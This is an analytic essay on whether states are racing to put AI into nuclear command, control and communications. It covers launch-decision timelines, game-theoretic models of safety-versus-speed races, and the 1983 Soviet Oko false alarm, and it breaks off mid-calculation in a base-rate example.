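# Arms-race dynamics in the integration of AI into nuclear command systems

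## Nuclear command, the uses of AI in it, and what counts as a race

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. The American system has about 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and radio links, and it grew piece by piece from the 1950s without an overall design. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for the system: the weapons must always be ready to fire if the president orders it, and must never fire otherwise. Computers have helped with this work since the early Cold War. The newer prospect is machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead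 of following rules that people wrote, and lately the kind of language models used in chatbots. Many analysts fear that states will rush to add these tools because each believes the others are doing so.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All nine are modernising their arsenals, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting any of these arsenals, New START, was signed in 2010 and expired on 5 February 2026. It held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Nothing has replaced it, and SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that neither country now publishes totals for the forces the treaty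 covered. New START did not cover software, so its expiry removed no rule about AI, but it left each side with less information about the other. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention AI.

### One warning, minute by minute

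The American procedure is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the procedure's timeline for responding to a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes. The data go at once to several warning centres, including those of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace warning command, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. By minute four the teams there must report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach to an emergency conference call. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, set out the response options and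 the likely deaths from each, and recommend an option. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. The president deliberates until about minute 17.

A military aide who is always close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase with a menu of strike plans and a secure link. The president then chooses a plan and gives a code as proof of identity, and by minute 20 the Pentagon has sent out a short coded order. Launch crews check its codes against those in their safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them all, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads land. Submarines begin firing later, at minute 35 to 40 on Blair's schedule, and no missile of either kind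 can be recalled after launch.

American practice is to seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally satellites and radars. Blair's timings show that this may do little to protect a hurried president, who could be on the phone, with the options already presented, before any radar has detected anything.

Estimates of the president's thinking time vary. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes after the briefing. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes from the first notification. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that two or three minutes at best remain after the attack is confirmed to be real.

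A missile launched from a submarine would leave even less time. Fired from near the American coast, it might arrive in only ten to fifteen minutes, by the usual estimates. On Blair's schedule, it could hit Washington while the president was still listening to advisers.

The hurry comes from launch on warning, the policy option of firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. A state can instead absorb the attack and then retaliate if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons and command system would survive. Two kinds of attack threaten that capability. Counterforce attacks target the enemy's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities. Decapitation attacks kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation. A government that fears either kind has a reason to fire early. This reasoning is decades old. The National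 Security Archive (2019) has published extracts from a Strategic Air Command history of 1968 that recommended firing on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

An American president can launch on warning but is not required to. A nuclear war could also start in ways other than a surprise attack. In a slowly worsening crisis, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, and software could influence their beliefs over a much longer period.

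### What machines do now and what AI could add

Most automation in nuclear command today follows rules. For example, a computer raises an alert when a sensor reading crosses a threshold that an engineer has set. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can trace why. Machine learning handles messier data but loses some of that traceability. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers and underlies language models, loses most of it. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, argues for distinguishing between these kinds of software because their risks differ so much.

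Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the existing automation and some likely additions. Stage by stage, the picture is roughly this:

| Stage | Rule-based automation now | What machine learning could add | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raises an alert when heat or flight path crosses a set threshold | Tells missiles from other objects; spots a faulty sensor | Summaries of intelligence on unusual activity before any launch |
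| Assessment | Combines satellite and radar data; predicts where and when warheads will land | Draws on many more sources; compares a signal with past launches | A plain-language account of the warning and the evidence for it |
| Conference | Shows the readiness of forces and the prepared options | Faster simulation of what each option would do | Draft briefings; answers to advisers' questions |
| Decision | Presents a menu that planners wrote in advance | Reorders targets as new intelligence arrives | New courses of action, with arguments for and against |
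| Order | Composes the coded message once the president has chosen | Routes it around jammed or damaged links | Little, since the format is fixed |
| Launch crews | Loads targets from the chosen plan | Predicts equipment failures in advance | Little beyond training |

The last column is mostly inferred from what language models do elsewhere, because governments publish almost nothing about such models in nuclear command.

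Every entry in the table is compatible with keeping a human in the loop, which means that nobody can use a weapon unless a person actively decides to use it. Strategic Command has promised to keep a human in the loop. The promise rules out automatic launch, but it doesn't settle how much software shapes what that person sees, which is the subject of the harder disputes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A Soviet officer famously resisted it in 1983 when he distrusted a false satellite alarm.

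Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the bias to be worst under the stress and time pressure of a crisis. Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, also worries about language models used well outside the formal command system. An analyst might use a model to help draft a routine assessment, that assessment might feed into a larger one, and the people who advise the president might not know that a model was involved.

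Specialists disagree about whether AI is already in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner had judged two months earlier that integration was very probably under way. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says that AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Some writers count rule-based software as AI and others don't, and an intelligence system that feeds a warning centre may or may not count as NC3. The evidence for recent integration is also weaker than it sounds. Part of it is agreements between AI companies and American nuclear weapons laboratories, which show that the laboratories are interested in language models but are very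 little evidence of what software warning centres use.

### The case for adoption

Advocates argue that satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can read in a crisis, and that software that combined the sources quickly could give commanders one coherent picture. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024, for instance, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could detect when a sensor is behaving oddly, which matters because technical faults have caused several false alarms. Software might also provide earlier warning by detecting launch preparations in satellite images. And if it sorted the data faster, the president would have more time to think.

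Another argument for AI is defensive. Much of the old equipment was safe from hackers because nobody had connected it to the internet, and its replacements will be more exposed. Software that watches for unusual behaviour and keeps messages moving when an enemy attacks the links therefore looks attractive.

The argument that AI would provide more time is the weakest of these, at least for a surprise attack. Satellites already report a launch within a minute, and a radar cannot see a missile until it rises into view, regardless of the radar's software. The remaining delays on Blair's schedule are about three minutes for initial assessment and up to five more for getting the president and advisers on the line. Faster analysis might save a minute or two, which matters when the whole deliberation lasts seven minutes, but much of the delay comes from reaching people by phone.

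Fewer false alarms would be a larger gain, but a filter strict enough to discard every false missile track may one day discard a true one. Engineers can check the filter against a long record of test launches, but there is no record of a nuclear missile attack to check it against. Agahi adds that recognising an attack is a different task from recognising a launch, because it depends on the political situation as well as on the signal.

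Saltini lists further weaknesses of deep learning, including confident errors, reasoning that nobody can fully inspect and new openings for hackers. These openings weaken the defensive argument. Models have improved a great deal since she wrote in early 2025, but they still lack a record of real attacks. Her standard, that no failure of the AI should be able to cause a catastrophe, seems sensible, and it favours narrow tasks backed up by an independent system.

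### When modernisation becomes a race

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe and prompt a response, even if neither government wants a war. Suppose a country builds software to track missile launchers, wanting only better warning. The same software might find its rival's mobile launchers, and a similar program might find submarines. The rival, now less sure that its forces would survive a first strike, may prepare to fire sooner or give more officers the authority to launch. The first country sees those preparations and feels less safe than when it began.

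The response need not involve AI. Saltini suggests that a state might invest in cyberattack or deception, or rewrite its doctrine. A security dilemma can therefore exist even when states are not copying each other's algorithms.

A state is racing, in the sense used here, if it adopts AI in nuclear command sooner, or with less testing, because of what it believes a rival is doing. Two states that replace forty-year-old equipment in the same decade will look as if they are racing, but they may not be. The United States last gave its nuclear command system a major upgrade in the 1980s. It is now replacing the warning satellites, the communications satellites and the airborne command posts, and Cortino and Murphy describe a programme with cost overruns and delays. Most of that work would be happening even if no other country had machine learning.

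The two motives mix, however. Saltini attributes the interest in AI both to ageing equipment and to the fear of falling behind adversaries. The question is whether a state would have adopted a system later, or tested it for longer, had it believed its rival was not advancing. Nobody can observe that directly, so only indirect evidence is available for each of the three claims that people usually treat as one when they talk about a race.

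One claim is that rivalry speeds adoption. Evidence for it would include leaders bringing a programme forward after learning of a rival's work, or planning documents that give the rival's AI as the reason for a date. Speeches are weaker evidence, because officials who want funding have an incentive to mention a rival. Evidence against the claim would include schedules that follow only the age of the equipment, or a state that holds back even though it thinks its rival is ahead.

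Another claim is that opacity adds risk, meaning that it is dangerous for a state not to see what AI a rival has put into its nuclear command, how well it works or what it may do. Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a state is adding AI to these systems could be destabilising. The best evidence for the claim would be a case in which leaders took a dangerous step, such as raising the alert level, because of a mistaken belief about a rival's system. Experiments in which uncertainty makes people choose riskier options would be weaker evidence. Finding that uncertainty makes leaders cautious would weaken the claim, as would finding that the truth is more alarming than the doubt. For example, a government that knew its submarines were visible would have better grounds for panic than one that only wondered whether they were.

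The third claim is that competition lowers safety standards. Supporting evidence would be a shortened or waived test, or a system that went into service before passing, with the rival as the stated or likely reason. Standards that hold or rise as competition sharpens would count against the claim, and the "never" half of the always/never requirement gives nuclear officers a strong motive to maintain them. But most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so looser rules in the rest of the military could affect nuclear command through shared equipment even if the nuclear rules stayed the same. Whether this has happened needs its own evidence in each case.

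These claims can be true or false independently. A state might hurry but still test thoroughly by spending more, or it might cut testing only to save money. The evidence will also be uneven, since the United States publishes far more about its nuclear command than Russia or China does. Finding no sign of a race in Moscow or Beijing is therefore much weaker evidence that there is none than the same finding in Washington.

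## A model of rivals who trade safety for speed

Game theorists have studied when rivalry gives a state good reason to cut corners on safety, and whether secrecy makes the temptation stronger. Their models can show what a government would have to believe for shortening a test to make sense, though not whether any government has done so. When the possible disaster is a nuclear war, the required beliefs are fairly extreme.

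The work starts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team could move faster by skimping on precautions, and the team with the best combination of skill and speed was certain to win. To their surprise, the danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's abilities, including its own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced the teams with two states developing a dangerous military technology and let luck affect the result. When luck matters enough, the danger is lower if the two states know each other's abilities than if each knows only its own.

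### The rules of the race

Each state has a capability, x, which stands for its money, talent and existing technology. Capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ, and stays fixed during the race. The state chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so the state's performance is k = x − s. A state with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.6 performs as well as one with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3.

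Better performance makes winning likelier. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Decisiveness is low early in a field's life, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when engineers are finishing something they understand.

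The winner puts its system into use. The system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. Enmity, η, measures how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. A rival's safe victory is a tenth as bad as a disaster at η = 0.1 and just as bad at η = 1.

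Each state then picks the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the other to pick. Suppose two states know they are equally capable and have both chosen safety s, so that each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4, and each extra win is worth ηs, the difference between its own success and its rival's. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now more likely to fail by δ. The gain, mηsδ/4, equals the loss, δ/2, when s = 2/(mη). If this value is greater than 1, both states take every precaution.

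Decisiveness (m) and enmity reduce safety in the same way, and for equal rivals only their product matters. With enmity at 0.9, two equal rivals are perfectly safe until m reaches about 2.2. At m = 5 their safety is 0.44, which means a 56% chance of disaster, and at m = 10 it is 0.22.

The mathematics is harder when the states are unequal, but the effects nearly always run in the same direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes either state safer. More decisiveness almost always adds risk, though in their simulations of fully open races the risk falls slightly once decisiveness (m) passes 20. They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds a great deal will still lower its safety standards when it faces one that minds less, because a less careful rival is harder to beat.

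### What happens when rivals can see each other

The model has three information conditions. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With private information, each state knows only its own. With public information, each knows both.

An extreme case shows why openness can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Let m be so high that the better performer always wins, and let η be 0.9.

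Under public information, the leader must stop the laggard from undercutting it. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the gap in capability. Winning is then worth that lower safety level to the laggard, while staying behind is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal at s = gap/η, where the laggard stops trying to overtake. The leader therefore chooses gap/η, or full safety if the gap is larger than η.

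Under private information, the leader cannot see the gap and must choose its safety level based on its own capability alone. Suppose every state sets its safety at a fixed fraction c of its capability. A state of capability x then beats any weaker rival, and a rival is weaker with probability x/μ. Reducing its safety by a small amount δ also lets the state beat rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to δ/(1 − c). Balancing gain against loss as before gives c = 1/(1 + η), so safety is x/(1 + η), capped at 1. Strong states can be more careful because they would usually win anyway.

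For a leader with a capability of 1.00, the two formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Laggard's capability | Gap | Risk if both capabilities are public | Risk if each state knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.53 | 0.47 | 48% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 11% | 47% |

Openness sharply raises the risk when it reveals that the rivals are closely matched, and lowers it when it reveals that one is far behind. Over all possible pairs, the two effects can cancel. With μ = 1.44 and the same enmity, the average-risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% whether each state knows both capabilities or only its own. The risk would be only 20% if neither state knew even its own capability, but every nuclear power knows at least something about its own.

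Those averages are for a race without luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the same μ and η at ordinary levels of decisiveness and found that secrecy is riskier than openness until m reaches about 6, after which openness is riskier. The crossover occurs because luck reduces the danger at different rates under the two conditions. The most dangerous open race is between near-equals, who soon stop sacrificing safety once doing so improves their odds only slightly. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and their behavior changes slowly as luck grows. When m is close to 0, no state gambles under either condition.

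The figure of 6 depends on those particular values of μ and η, and nobody knows how to measure m for a real technology. The qualitative result still holds, and it complicates the claim that opacity adds risk. In the model, opacity adds risk when luck matters a good deal or when the rivals are far apart, but reduces it when they are nearly level and small leads count for a lot. To know which case applies to two nuclear states, an analyst would need to know how far apart their software is, which neither state is likely to disclose.

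### How well nuclear command fits

In the basic model, one state wins the race, and only its system can fail. But if two rivals both add AI to their nuclear warning systems, both systems run for years, and a failure in either could start a war.

A variant by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closer to the nuclear case. It defines overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety choices, with weight γ on the winner's. Only the winner's choice counts when γ = 1, as before, but both count equally when γ = 0.5, which is the natural setting for a pair of warning systems.

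The variant is more dangerous because states take less care. Only the state that takes care loses speed, but part of the benefit now goes to making its rival's victory safe, which the careful state values less. When the states have no information about capabilities, the original formula for safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.9, safety falls to 55% of its former level. The same factor applies to two states that know they are equal, and at m = 5 their chance of disaster rises from 56% to 76%. Weak states become more careful because their choices now matter even in defeat, but this effect is too small to make up the difference. Risk also rose in simulations of open races.

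Even this variant probably understates the risk. If each of two independent systems has a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, while the weighted average is 5%. Risk also accumulates over time, so a 1% chance each year becomes about 18% over twenty years. On the other hand, engineers have time to find and fix faults in a system that runs for years, and the model doesn't account for repairs.

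*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every player, not just a single winner, ends up with a working system and uses it to compete for a prize. The players choose how loosely to restrain their systems. Looser systems compete better, but beyond an unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the least restrained system determines the risk for all. In equilibrium, every player chooses the same level of restraint, even if their attitudes to risk differ, and which levels can last depends on the player who most wants to win.

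Polborn represents decisiveness by α, which can outweigh almost any fear of catastrophe. Suppose both players consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good. They can sustain a given level of restraint only if loosening it by 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.024α%, which is 0.24% when α is 10 and 2.4% when α is 100. If α is high enough, both players abandon restraint completely.

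Total recklessness is also always a possible outcome in the model. If one state has abandoned caution, a rival that shows restraint loses the contest without making anyone safer. This result depends on the shared threshold and fits nuclear command badly, because a state with a reckless rival can still make war less likely by preventing false alarms in its own warning centre.

The model's results depend more on the values chosen for its parameters than on its structure. Most of the alarming results above use an enmity of 0.9, meaning that a rival's victory is 90% as bad as a disaster. That might be about right for two states racing to build a new kind of weapon, but it is very hard to believe for accidental nuclear war, because few leaders would think a rival's better warning software nearly as bad as the destruction of their own cities. If η is 0.1 instead, two equal rivals take every precaution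 until m reaches 20 in the basic model, or 19 in the variant where both systems count.

Decisiveness is probably low as well, at least while both sides keep a second-strike capability, because a slightly better picture of incoming missiles gains a side nothing if its rival can still retaliate. The exception is software that finds mobile launchers or submarines, where the security dilemma is sharpest. A small lead in this software could be worth a great deal, and a rival's success could look like a mortal threat, so decisiveness and enmity would both rise. Under the model, AI that finds weapons is therefore much more worrying than AI that sorts radar data.

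The model leaves out another way that competition can lower standards. In the model, states know exactly how much danger they add by cutting safety. Real officials may not, especially when the software has never faced a real attack. An official who believes that skipping a test adds no risk may skip it to meet a deadline, even without enmity or decisiveness.

The assumption that safety always reduces performance is also too strong for nuclear command. A warning system that raises fewer false alarms without missing real attacks is safer and performs better. But safety does reduce speed when it requires testing, which takes time, or human checks, which take minutes that a leader may not have.

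### Missiles and satellites

The missile race of the 1950s is the closest to nuclear command of the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer with the model. It is their example of a state that believes it is far behind and cannot see its rival's true position. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

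This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a nuclear programme, but weaker evidence for the model. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered that the gap was false, and something else must have driven it. The model is about lost safety, but Emery-Xu and colleagues don't report any missile that went into service with less testing because of the supposed gap. The mistake doesn't quite fit the model either, because the Air Force was confidently wrong, while states in the model are uncertain about each other but right on average.

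Their example of an open race between near-equals is the space race. Before October 1957 each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower was in no hurry. The Soviet launch of Sputnik that month made this progress public. Eisenhower then made the delayed American project a priority. A launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

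This is the stronger of the two cases on timing, because a leader brought a programme forward after learning what a rival had done, which is the kind of evidence the claim about faster adoption needs. It is weaker evidence that competition lowers safety. Haste may have contributed to the failed launch in December, but new rockets often failed, and losing a satellite harms nobody on the other side, so the case lacks the shared disaster that is central to the model.

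The remaining two cases also match the model. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, and countries such as Argentina and Brazil, openly far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues have only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, and they picked the cases to illustrate the logic. Treaties, sanctions and alliances also shaped all these decisions. The atomic bomb is their example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. But the United States had also entered a world war as certainty grew, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

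In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### What newer models add

Several models from 2025 and 2026 address similar questions about companies or states racing to build very powerful AI. They test whether the earlier results depend on how Emery-Xu and colleagues set up the game, though none is about nuclear command.

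There is good support for the roles of decisiveness and enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Racing is the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level, the winner gains much more than the loser, and both are fairly sure what it takes to succeed. As the cost of a catastrophe rises relative to the prize, a mutual pause first becomes possible, and then pausing becomes each state's best choice whatever the other does. Because nuclear war is among the most costly catastrophes, this supports the suspicion that the standard examples overstate how readily nuclear states would race.

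The threat of a severe disaster may not stop rivals from racing, though. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that two countries may still speed up when the perceived risks exceed the gains from being first, although cooperation is then easier to sustain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that companies in a large enough market race towards a technology whose expected value, once they have it, is negative.

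The finding that near-equality is dangerous is less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can catch up over time. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. A state that is behind but still able to catch up may therefore be more dangerous than an equal. Between milder rivals, the laggard holds back from the risky technology until it catches up, and the shared risk rises when it does.

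Openness looks better in models where states can respond to each other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, so it can use information about its rival's strength only to decide how hard to compete. In a longer game, openness can also help both sides hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of the research. When the risk is low, the firms race. At middling risk they may race or keep pace with safety research, and when the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If each firm can hide its latest work for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

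Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China. Hiding would be especially easy in nuclear command, because satellites can't photograph a software update to a warning system. Under this model, that makes disclosure proposals attractive if states could check what they were told. However, the model's assumption that only the most advanced technology creates danger transfers poorly to nuclear command, where an outdated warning system can be the one that fails.

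Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models a race in which a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If it is short enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. When firms have only moderate trust in each other, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

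In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can lead companies to release a product too early, but they may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experience. Nuclear states would get little of this benefit because they rarely publish the failures of their warning systems, so each would have to learn mainly from its own.

A recent experiment gives a rough idea of how people's behaviour can differ from that of the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised that player's risk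 of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no safer than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict how safely they played. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. That result came from exploratory analysis, but it held up in every version of the analysis. The finding in the title has weaker support. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions, and it applied only after both players had chosen safely.

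If the pattern is real, it counts against the reassuring part of the public-information result, that a player who sees they are far behind will give up and let the leader be careful. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave if their own haste might ruin both sides.

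## Soviet warning systems in 1983: Oko and RYAN

In 1983 the Soviet Union had two fairly new systems for warning of an American nuclear attack. Oko ("eye") was a group of satellites that watched for missile launches. RYAN was an intelligence programme, supported by a computer model, that looked for signs of an attack before any launch. Neither used machine learning, but both gave automated assessments to people who had little experience of the systems' mistakes, when relations with the United States were probably the worst in twenty years.

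### Satellites that looked sideways

Soviet designers drew up the plan for an integrated warning system in 1972. Like the American system, it paired satellites with ground radars so that each could check the other, as Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that radars alone gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and that satellites raised this to about 30.

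Each satellite carried an infrared telescope that could pick out a burning missile against black space, but not against the Earth. The satellite therefore had to watch the American bases from the side, so that a rising missile would appear just beyond the edge of the planet. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, fewer natural events look like missiles from this angle. Podvig adds that the sideways view was also practical because it allowed simpler sensors and because a satellite stationed high above America would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil.

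The satellites followed elongated orbits that took them almost 40,000 kilometres from the Earth. Each could watch the bases for only about six hours a day, so four were needed to keep watch around the clock. The design allowed for nine, so that several could watch at once and some would still see a launch if sunlight, or its reflection off clouds, blinded the others. In 1983, the problem was instead that glare looked like a missile.

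### Was Oko rushed into service?

The military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, although no more than two of its satellites were working at any time that year. Until 1981 the satellites could not observe the operational American bases from their orbits. Podvig thinks that they were observing test launches from California and that the 1978 decision mostly concerned the ground control centre. Of the 13 satellites launched by 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and this destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

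In early 1981 controllers moved the satellites to where they could see the bases. By mid-1982 seven were working, and Oko went on combat duty that year. Malfunctions and software problems continued. Of two satellites launched between April and July 1983, one destroyed itself in August and the other never reached its working orbit. Podvig's list of satellite lifetimes implies that seven were working that September. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the number as nine, but by Podvig's later account the system did not reach nine until 1987.

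The military declared Oko ready while it was still unreliable, but it is much less clear whether it did so because of the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty during the false alarm of 1983, complained that the hardware had been rushed into service. He may have been right, but he believed that investigators were trying to make him a scapegoat, which gave him an obvious interest in blaming the hardware. *Zona otvetstvennosti* (Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian volume honouring the general who commanded the warning forces, includes a later commander's recollection that the party leadership and the government set the deadlines for such systems. That makes political pressure plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test to meet a deadline or moved a date forward because of an American system.

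Some evidence suggests that the Soviet military did not rush Oko into service. The Arms Control Association describes the system as "newly installed" in September 1983, but ten years had passed between the plan and combat duty, and the military withheld full acceptance until the satellites could watch the bases continuously. In 1979 the government ordered a better system that could look down at the Earth's surface, but its first satellite did not fly until 1991. Podvig also argues that Soviet planners expected fairly little of early warning, since they wanted the system to detect a massive attack and did not require it to catch isolated launches. Oko's history is decent evidence that the Soviet military tolerated low standards for a warning system, but it only weakly supports the claim that competition caused them.

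### The night of 26 September

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in command of the satellite control centre south of Moscow. His job was to check any satellite warning before it went to the main warning command. Shortly after midnight an alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more launches then appeared on the display.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a huge attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

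The missing radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. The radars could detect a land-based missile only during about the last 13 minutes of its flight, so even in a real attack they would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour. If Petrov decided before then, he was relying on the small number of missiles reported and his doubts about the equipment. The small number was good evidence against a massive strike on Soviet missile silos, but weaker evidence against a limited strike on the leadership in Moscow, which Soviet officials also feared.

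It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov alone. His later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information, so the warnings may have gone up the chain of command automatically while he was still deciding. Forden and colleagues say that outsiders do not know what launch arrangements were in force at the time. His superiors investigated him and reprimanded him for leaving details out of his logbook, but did not punish him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

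Forden and colleagues later calculated that, when the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued almost exactly to the sun. The satellite's sideways view was supposed to keep sunlight out of its sensors, but near the autumn equinox, high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensors, as bright as a missile's exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

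They call this explanation a guess because it depends on high clouds being present that day. In his history, Podvig blames software that could not handle reflections from the sun. The two accounts are compatible, since the sensors may have picked up real light that the software misread.

Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic so that it could view the bases from two angles, since glare was unlikely to fool both satellites. Forden and colleagues treat this as support for their explanation, but Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered the same orbital position in 1981, so at least part of the plan predated the alarm.

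### What a single alarm is worth

Some arithmetic supports Petrov's distrust of a lone sensor. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a million days there would be about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. If the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is

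(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1%

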